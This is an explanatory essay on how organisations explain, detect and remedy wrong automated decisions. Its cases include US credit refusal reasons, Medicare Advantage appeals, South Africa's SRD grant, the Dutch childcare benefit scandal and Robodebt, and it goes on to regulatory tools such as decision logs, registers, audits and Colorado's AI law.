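Some wrong decisions will take effect even if the organisation checks its facts and gives notice first. The person affected then has to find out why the decision was made and get someone to review it. If the same fault has affected thousands of people, most of whom will never complain, the organisation also has to find them and put things right.

### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

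American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or explain how to ask for them. It can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons. If the lender used a credit report, it must also name the company that supplied the report, disclose any score it relied on, and tell the applicant about the rights to get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

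A reason such as "debts in collection" is useful mainly because the applicant may know it is false. If the debt belongs to someone with a similar name, the applicant can dispute the record and apply again. But the notice does not have to explain how a fact counted against them. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" when it means the applicant moved too recently. So an applicant can learn that their card balances were a problem without learning whether they should have paid off $500 or $5,000.

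### Two methods, two reasons

In a traditional scorecard, each fact about the applicant earns points, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches the pass mark. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender looks for the facts on which the applicant scored furthest below other applicants. Under the commentary, the lender may compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 80, the applicant scored 45, and those who only just pass are mostly young, with short credit histories and small card balances.

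| | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 30 |
| Card balances | 25 | 35 | 50 |

The lender can find the main reason by comparing the applicant with either all applicants or those who just passed. The first method gives the short credit history, which is 25 points below average, and the second gives the card balances.

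Reasons are also harder to give when a model is complex, because the effect of one fact can depend on another. Suppose a model puts the risk of default at 5 percent for someone with a settled job and low card balances, 7 percent if only the job is new, 8 percent if only the balances are high, and 20 percent if both are true. The lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. Together, the two problems add 15 percentage points to an applicant's risk. If the new job is counted first, it adds 2 points and the balances add 13. If the balances are counted first, they add 3 and the job adds 12. A common method, Shapley values, averages over every possible order. It assigns 7 points to the job and 8 to the balances, which makes the balances the main reason.

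Another method is to find the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal. Suppose the model counts a job as new for the first six months, and the applicant has been in theirs for five. Waiting a month would lower the risk to 8 percent and get the loan approved, while paying down the balances might take $4,000. Waiting is the smaller change, so a lender using this method would give the new job as the reason for the refusal.

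Both answers describe the model correctly, but an applicant who hears only about the balances could spend a year paying them off needlessly. A lender free to choose its method can also pick the one that gives the least awkward reasons. A regulator could limit this by requiring lenders to commit to a method in advance and to test, on a sample of refusals, whether changing the stated fact would change the result.

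### Which US rules still stand

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons however complicated its algorithm is, and may not use an algorithm that makes this impossible. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the closest reason on the official sample form if it wasn't the real one.

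The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). However, the circulars had only interpreted the law, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, points out that the withdrawals changed no statute, regulation or official interpretation. A lender must still give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, and the applicant can still sue if it does not. But the bureau said that it would not prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance, and an applicant who receives a plausible but inaccurate reason is unlikely to discover the problem alone.

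The rules against discrimination have weakened more. Regulators had long treated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group without a good enough business reason. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November the CFPB moved to drop disparate impact from Regulation B. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but a learned model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. A refusal notice cannot reveal that pattern because it concerns only one applicant.

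### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the bloc's highest court, considered what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The explanation may also have been wrong, because the information she received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

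The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how this led to the result. The formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. This is close to the method that looks for the smallest change, though the court did not require that method.

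An expert in the Austrian proceedings thought the company should go further and disclose the formula, the value assigned to each fact, and a list of scores from the six months before and after, so that the woman could check the explanation. The court instead ruled that if a company believes disclosure would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

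This is a reasonable compromise because a judge with access to the model can spot a false explanation that the applicant could not detect, but the process is slow. An Austrian court ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get that decision enforced.

The European right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, including scores like SCHUFA's that a lender relies on heavily, and people have to ask for the explanation. American lenders send a refusal notice without being asked, whether a person or a computer made the decision, but the notice contains less information. A law could combine the two by requiring every notice to include one realistic change that would have led to approval.

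### How few Medicare refusals reach an appeal

In 2024, private Medicare plans, known as Medicare Advantage, wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests for prior approval, or 7.7 percent of those they decided. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 percent of the refusals, and that insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals.

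The insurers reversed about 380,000 of the roughly 470,000 refusals that were appealed, or about four out of five. This is not the error rate for all refusals, because nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if all the unappealed refusals were right, to almost 98 percent, if they were all wrong. Appeals cannot narrow this range, because strong cases and expensive treatments are more likely to be appealed. Some reversals also happen because the doctor sends in a missing record, and the first refusal may have been reasonable without it.

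A random audit gives a much better estimate of how many refusals are wrong. The inspector general of the US health department had doctors examine 250 refusals from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13 percent were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, according to KFF, more than 80 percent of appeals succeeded. The audit's sample was small and is now old, but if its rate still held in 2024, about 530,000 refusals would have been wrong, at least 150,000 more than the insurers reversed.

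Reversal rates are a poor way to compare insurers. Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals its members appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51.0 percent. Centene may have made worse first decisions, or it may have been more willing to change them. If a regulator penalized high reversal rates, an insurer could lower its rate by rejecting more appeals.

The figures for 2025 give even less information about how many people appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 percent of standard requests and that 67 percent of appeals succeeded. These averages cover fewer insurers than the 2024 data, so the lower success rate may not reflect a real fall. The insurers have to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, and one that reports no successful appeals doesn't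 have to say whether it received any appeals.

Appeals succeeded less often in privately run Medicaid plans (47 percent) and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43 percent) than in Medicare Advantage, possibly because a Medicare Advantage case automatically goes to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own refusal. Government inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to examine first appeals more carefully. Other programmes could adopt automatic review without requiring patients to do anything more.

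### The South African grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows that an appeal process can be almost useless. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to around 8 million people. People apply online, and software checks their details against government databases and their bank accounts. If more than R624 entered an applicant's accounts during the month, the system generally treats them as having enough to live on.

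Suppose a woman's brother paid R1,000 into her account towards their mother's funeral. The bank check counted it as income and the system rejected her application. She had 90 days to appeal, again online, but could only use evidence she had provided with her application. Because the application form had no place for extra documents, she could not show what the money was for at either stage.

The appeal tribunal saw much the same information as the software, so it would usually reach the same result even when that information was wrong. Under such rules, a low success rate for appeals would be as poor a guide to accuracy as Medicare's high one, although an official could present it as evidence that the decisions were right.

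In January 2025 the high court in Pretoria ruled for the campaigners in Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The government's lawyers had conceded that the appeal was too narrow, and the court lifted the ban on new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the regulation. It also:

- declared the database and bank checks invalid;
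- ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices as well as online;
- held that "income" meant regular money from work, business or investments, which excludes one-off gifts;
- found it unlawful that 10 to 15 percent of successful applicants went unpaid each month.

The Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable way to test the means of so many people, and said that appeals would correct any mistakes. Its argument about scale has some force, since 14 million people applied in March 2023 and staff could not interview them all. But the appeals it relied on could not correct these mistakes. The campaigners cited a 2021 estimate, based on the age of the employment records, that the checks could wrongly reject 35 percent of eligible people. The judge also doubted that a wider appeal would be enough, because applicants would wait too long for it.

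The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not given judgment three months later. An appeal normally suspends the order in South Africa, so the old rules can continue in the meantime. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's warning that complying could cost up to R139 billion a year, about four times the grant's 2024/25 budget. But the high court had also ordered the government to raise the grant and the income limit over time, and letting people explain a bank deposit would presumably cost far less.

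### How the Dutch childcare benefit scandal happened

Dutch parents who work or study can claim a benefit that covers most of the cost of registered childcare, and they pay the rest. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the amount after the year ends.

From 2013 the authority used a learned model to give each claim a risk score, and staff checked the claims with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. Staff could see that a claim had a high score but not why. The model did not select all the victims, because investigators also pursued childcare agencies they suspected of fraud. In some cases they stopped the benefit of every parent who used an agency before establishing what each had done.

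The way the authority then reclaimed benefits did the most damage. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents owe €2,000. If they could prove they had paid only €1,500 of their share, the authority could decide that they had not met the conditions and reclaim all €10,000. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed about €417, since the missing €500 was a twenty-fourth of the cost. A lost receipt or missing signature could also lead to full repayment, and over several years families could end up owing tens of thousands of euros. The authority refused ordinary instalment plans to parents it judged, often on very little evidence, to have acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

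Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, agreed for years that the law required all-or-nothing recovery and changed its view only in October 2019. An official who reviewed a family's file properly could therefore still uphold a ruinous demand, and so could a judge on appeal. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the selected families would still have faced the same rule.

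In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

### Compensation by 2026

The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Early estimates were that about 26,000 families were affected, but more than 60,000 parents eventually asked for an assessment. According to Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate's record of government answers, about 60 percent of recognised victims received €30,000 after a full assessment. According to a copy of the answers on berthub.eu, the rest received more, the average payment was about €40,400, and the total had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. That total and average imply around 42,000 recognised parents.

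The whole operation has a budget of €11.3 billion over several years, or roughly €270,000 for each of those parents. Much of it pays for other things, including further damages, debts, support from local councils, separate schemes for children and former partners, and a large organisation to assess the cases.

By February 2026 the government had completed the last full assessments. But *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) acknowledges that parents with further losses had been waiting a long time for a final settlement. A government document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen gives a target of compensating all parents financially by the end of 2027, eight years after the Council of State changed its view.

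The delay comes largely from working out what each family lost. A parent may have to show that a debt from 2014 led to a job loss in 2016, when the papers that would prove it were lost in an eviction. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation that helps parents with these claims, says its method has cost more than planned partly because the ministry wants so many documents. Another route pays fixed sums and is faster. But according to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, no further damage is presumed under this route if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, unless the parent supplies more evidence. This prevents large payments for small mistakes, but €1,900 can be a month's rent and food for a family with no savings.

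The €30,000 minimum payment was meant to be quick and generous. It spared many parents from proving how much they were owed, but the authority still had to decide who qualified, and such a large payment gave people with weak claims a good reason to apply. Automatic refunds of the wrongly reclaimed money, with interest and a modest fixed sum, might have reached most families sooner. Assessors could then have started with those who had lost homes or businesses.

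### What makes repair possible

Exchanges could cancel trades after the 2010 flash crash because they knew exactly who had traded what and at what price. Few wrong decisions about people are as easy to reverse, though some are much easier than others.

| | Can records show the right result? | Can the organisation list everyone affected? | Must people claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken trades | Yes | Yes | No |
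| 2023 Medicaid fault | Usually | Yes | No |
| Robodebt | No, fortnightly pay was often missing | Yes | Mostly not |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Often not | Not reliably | Yes |

An organisation that keeps the inputs to each decision and the version of the software that made it can correct a fault and rerun the old cases. Suppose a lender finds that its system misread self-employed applicants' income for six months. If it stored their figures, it can recalculate 50,000 decisions overnight and write to the 900 people it should have approved. If it kept only the final scores, it would have to ask every self-employed applicant from those six months to apply again.

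Sometimes the data needed to correct a decision was never recorded. Robodebt's files lacked fortnightly earnings for many debts, so nobody could work out the correct amounts from them. The government could still identify and cancel every debt that relied on averaging. That will have forgiven some real overpayments, but checking every case could have taken years, and the state had failed to collect the evidence.

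An agency should look for victims by tracing everyone the fault could have affected. If it looks only at people who complained, it will miss most of them, for the reasons in the visibility formula. If 2,000 people lost money and 30 percent respond to an invitation to claim, 1,400 get nothing. They are likely to include people who have moved, are ill, or no longer open letters from the agency. Paying automatically reaches nearly all of them, though some payments will go to people who suffered little.

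A correction must also reach everyone who received the original decision. The agency may have passed a debt to a private collector or reported a fraud finding to another department. Gilman warns that an accusation of fraud can become a permanent record that limits someone's chances of getting housing and work. Cancelling the accusation in the agency's system does not remove it from a landlord's screening report.

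### Losses that money cannot restore

A refund with interest roughly makes up the loss for someone who paid a false debt from savings, but it does much less for someone who sold their car to pay and then lost their job because they could no longer get to work. In Michigan, according to Gilman, more than a thousand people whom MiDAS falsely accused declared bankruptcy, and marriages broke down.

According to official figures, more than 1,600 children of parents affected by the Dutch scandal were placed in care between 2015 and 2021. Statistics Netherlands found no sign that this happened more often than in comparable families, so the scandal may not have caused many of these placements. But where debt did contribute, the family cannot recover the years its children spent elsewhere. The Dutch government has conceded that for some parents and children no amount of money can fully make up for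 what happened.

Wrongly refusing medical care can also cause permanent harm. An insurer that discovers after three years that it should have approved a scan can repay a patient who bought the scan privately. It can also approve a scan for a patient who went without, but a cancer that the earlier scan could have detected may have spread by then.

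## Records, outside inspection and who bears the cost

People who lost jobs, homes or treatment because of a wrong decision had no control over the system that made it, while the organisation that did control it often saved money. A trading firm that sends bad orders loses its own money, as Knight Capital did, so it has a strong reason to stop. An insurer that wrongly refuses a £1,000 treatment keeps the £1,000 unless the patient appeals and wins.

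Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses treatments that cost £1,000 each, 2 percent of the refused patients appeal, and half of those win. The insurer then pays for one treatment in 100 and keeps an average of £990 per wrong refusal. Appeals alone would cancel that gain only if the insurer had to pay each successful patient £100,000. Insurers have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and their doctors' consciences, but patients whose employer chose the plan can't easily go elsewhere. Public agencies face a similar imbalance. HMRC expected to save £60 million from its child benefit checks and paid only £3,200 in compensation.

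An organisation can weaken any safeguard it runs itself, by auditing fewer cases, reclassifying errors or raising the threshold for halting the system. Someone outside therefore has to be able to see the errors and force the organisation to stop. Robodebt's outside critics never had both powers, because the tribunal could correct only the case in front of it and the Ombudsman relied on the departments for evidence.

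### What has made governments cancel systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated government systems that officials had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 33 were in the United States and Canada, 10 in the UK, 11 elsewhere in Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. More than half were in policing and law, where many places had banned facial recognition. Twelve concerned welfare and benefit fraud, and only one concerned health.

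The most common factor in the cancellations was the government's own doubt that the system worked, which played a part in 31 cases. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26 cancellations, press investigations to 24, legal action to 19 and critical official reviews to 12. Many cases had several causes. Half of the systems were in use when officials cancelled them, so people could already have been harmed.

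The researchers found their cases by searching news and official documents and by asking experts and campaigners. This method probably exaggerates the influence of the press, because an agency that quietly dropped a bad system would be hard to find. They also had no count of the faulty systems that kept running. They gathered the cases in 2020, so the study omits later ones such as HMRC's interruption of its child benefit checks. Still, the study suggests that outside pressure often matters, and outsiders can apply it only if they have information.

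| | Who holds the data | Who may inspect it | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | The organisation, sometimes its supplier | Usually a regulator or court, on request | Nothing, until someone asks |
| Public register | The government | Anyone | Criticism, perhaps a lawsuit |
| Incident reports | The regulator | The regulator, sometimes the public | An investigation or recall |
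| Independent test | The organisation, which gives the tester access | The tester | A delayed launch or a halt, if the law provides for one |
| Bank's model review | The bank | Its own experts and bank supervisors | Usually a correction by the bank |

### Decision logs

A decision log is the software's record of each case. An inspector can repeat a decision only if the log includes the data the software used, the source of each item, the software version and the output. The log should also record what a reviewer did with the output and how long they took.

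The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which is too short for decisions whose results take a year to appear. Keeping detailed logs for longer increases the amount of sensitive data that could be stolen, but deleting them can make a wrong decision impossible to reconstruct.

Someone also has to read the logs. Cigna's internal records showed how little time its doctors spent on each refusal, but the public learned this from journalists.

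### Public registers

Redden and colleagues found that press coverage often revealed systems that few people had known about. They recommend that governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, as cities such as Amsterdam and Helsinki already do. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a 2025 proposal from AUTO-WELF, a research project in eight countries, calls for a European register. This register would include simple systems outside the AI Act and systems that caseworkers operate, so it would cover a scheme like Robodebt.

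A register can stay empty if nobody enforces it. The UK made entries compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but by late November none had registered a system under the new requirement. Departments have since published dozens of entries.

Even a complete register would have done little about Robodebt, because critics already knew that the scheme averaged people's incomes. A register entry would be more useful if it gave the latest audited error rate, the sample size and the number of appeals. An agency could publish these figures without telling fraudsters how it selects claims.

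### Incident reports

American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near misses to a confidential national system, largely without fear of punishment. Analysts look for patterns across airlines. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, contrast this with finance, where firms report failures to regulators and the reports rarely become public. They propose a shared database in which regulators would describe trading incidents but leave out the times, to protect confidential business information. They tested it on 2,999 invented incidents, so their test can show how such a database might work but not whether it would prevent failures.

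In benefits and credit, a caseworker who sees one odd refusal may not know that it is part of a pattern, whereas a pilot usually knows when two planes have nearly collided. A reporting rule therefore needs a clear trigger, such as a fault that has affected more than 100 people or an audit that finds an error rate above the permitted limit. Staff also need a way to report directly to the regulator, because a warning can take months to reach senior leaders, as it did with New Zealand's winter energy payments.

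The AI Act will require companies that supply high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in credit scoring could count.

### Independent testing

The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, software that predicted where burglaries would happen. According to Redden and colleagues, the review contributed to the state's decision not to continue with the software. Faults are cheapest to find before launch, but testing at that stage cannot show how staff will use the system under pressure, so testers also need random samples of real decisions afterwards.

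Requiring a test is not enough if the organisation decides whether the requirement applies. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found only 18 audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers could decide that their tools had too little influence on hiring to be covered.

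A better arrangement would have the regulator choose the tester and the organisation pay. The tester also needs the right data, which for the American health score included patients' medical records.

### Guidance on banks' models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. They asked banks to keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers check them, and monitor how they performed. The guidance's central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017.

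The three agencies replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and software that only follows fixed rules. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies plan to ask banks about their use of AI.

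The 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", and the new version narrows this to "adverse financial consequences". Under either definition, the guidance protects the bank more than its applicants, since a wrongful refusal costs the bank little and never appears in its repayment records. To protect applicants, supervisors would have to ask for evidence on wrongful refusals, such as repayment results from loans made to randomly chosen applicants who scored below the cutoff.

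### Medical devices after sale

Software that diagnoses or treats patients can count as a medical device. In the United States, its maker must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The FDA publishes many of these reports and can press for a recall. EU law requires makers to have a surveillance plan and to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents, a requirement that is closer to a CUSUM alarm. National authorities can restrict a device or take it off the market.

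These rules work better for a broken pump than for a model that gradually gets worse. Suppose software that should detect 90 percent of cancers now detects 80 percent. A hospital with 20 cancers a year would expect four misses instead of two, which could easily be bad luck. Across 100 such hospitals there would be 400 misses instead of 200, too large a difference to blame on chance, but nobody would see it unless somebody combined the hospitals' figures.

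Nobody yet tracks how AI medical devices perform in use across the whole United States. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, notes that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 of them without a central way to do so. In November, Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, was looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices after deployment. ECRI's head also urged hospitals to decide, before buying a device, who can take it offline.

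The FDA has not settled how much monitoring to expect from makers. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* describes draft guidance from January 2025 that advised makers to have a plan for detecting changes in performance. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that companies would rather rely on their existing complaint and quality systems. That would avoid duplicate work, but complaints are a poor way to find errors that neither doctor nor patient notices. In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on monitoring generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

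Meanwhile, the agency has loosened oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can check themselves, as Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes. This relies on clinicians catching mistakes, and the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt that they will. Harvey's *Sharp focus* (2026) notes that the UK, EU and US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026, and warns that this helps only if regulators enforce and fund the monitoring.

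Device rules also don't cover much of the software used to decide who gets care. In 2016 Congress excluded administrative software from the American definition of a device. The exclusion includes programs that determine eligibility for health benefits or predict patients' use of care from past claims. The FDA would therefore usually not monitor an insurer's approval software, and it probably would not monitor the health score that predicted cost.

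### Colorado's AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the new law drops the earlier one's duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

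The new law covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as loans, healthcare and public benefits. An organisation must give notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain the software's role and how to correct false data. The person affected can also ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The organisation must keep records for three years to show that it complied, though the law does not clearly require it to keep the inputs to each decision.

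Because of exemptions, most of the law does not apply to health insurers, most healthcare providers or FDA-regulated devices. The law also excludes some fraud-prevention activities, which might exempt a system like MiDAS. It covers decisions about public benefits, but its duties fall on persons "doing business in Colorado", which may not include state agencies.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. This grace period expires in 2030. For the first year, legislators funded the equivalent of 0.4 employees, or two days' work a week. The law also voids contract terms that would let a software company and its customer shift their own liability for discrimination to each other, so both have a reason to test the software.

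The details were still unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by xAI, an AI company, could delay the law. The October draft presumed that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this would catch reviewers who had independently reached the same conclusion. Reviewers can do so, but the draft lets an organisation rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Without the presumption, a company could call almost any decision independent.

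California's rules on automated decisions begin the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, and that they do not cover public benefits.

### An ombudsman and Australia's framework

AUTO-WELF also proposes that each EU country appoint an "Algorithm Ombudsman" to represent people affected by automated welfare. The office would protect their rights, try to reduce harm and keep a record of what went wrong. This could help with scattered errors, because one official would see complaints from many people who each thought their problem was unusual.

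The proposal does not specify the ombudsman's powers, although these would largely determine whether the office worked. Australia had an ombudsman during Robodebt, and departments used his report to defend the scheme. A new office would need direct access to case files, staff who can audit a sample of them, and its own legal advice. It would also need the power to suspend adverse decisions, or at least to ask a court to do so quickly.

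After the Robodebt inquiry, Australia's government agreed to consider a general legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025, covering safeguards before launch, notice to people affected and monitoring. No law had followed by March 2026. Under a narrower duty that starts on 10 December 2026, federal agencies and many companies must describe in their privacy policies how they use software in significant decisions. People will learn from this that a system exists but not how often it is wrong.

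### Fines, compensation and personal liability

A fine for each proven wrong refusal has little effect if hardly anyone appeals. A regulator could instead estimate the total number of wrong refusals from a random sample. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 requests worth £1,000 each, and inspectors check 400 of them at random and find that 80 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 20 percent, with a plausible range of about 16 to 24 percent. At the lower figure, the regulator would charge the insurer £1.6 million, however few patients had appealed. Medicare's contractors already use samples this way to recover overpayments from doctors.

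Fines work less well on a public agency, because taxpayers pay them and the managers may lose nothing. Compensation at least reaches the people harmed, and it could come from the budget of the unit that made the mistake. If HMRC had paid £50 to each of the 14,156 families it cleared, it would have paid about £708,000, which is more than 200 times what it did pay but only about 1 percent of the expected savings. Payments this small would do more to get managers' attention than to remove the financial incentive those savings create.

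Personal liability affects the people who make the choices. After the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many out of their accounts, regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier. But customers noticed that failure at once. The supervisors responsible for MiDAS were not held liable.

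Punishing officials for every wrong decision would give them a strong reason to hide errors or avoid useful software. It makes more sense to punish them for skipping a required audit, ignoring an alarm or misleading an inspector. These failures are easier to prove, and an official who reports a high error rate would not be punished for it.

### The cost of compliance

Crenshaw complains that Colorado published no estimate of what its rules would cost businesses, and asks for at least a year to comply after the final rules appear. It is fair to ask for an estimate, since the cost could push some organisations back to manual work. Applicants might then wait longer for decisions, and the high rate of improper SNAP refusals suggests those decisions might be no more accurate.

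For a large agency, checking the software should still be much cheaper than deciding cases by hand. In the earlier examples, auditing 100 decisions a week took five or six people, while deciding 10,000 cases a month by hand took about 60. A council that decides 30 housing claims a month might spend more on logs, tests and audits than the software saves. It could share auditors with other councils that use the same system, or reasonably choose not to use the software.

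If a law covers only automated decisions, an agency can avoid inspection by returning to manual ones. Auditing a random sample of adverse decisions, whether staff or software made them, would remove the incentive to switch and show which process produces fewer mistakes.
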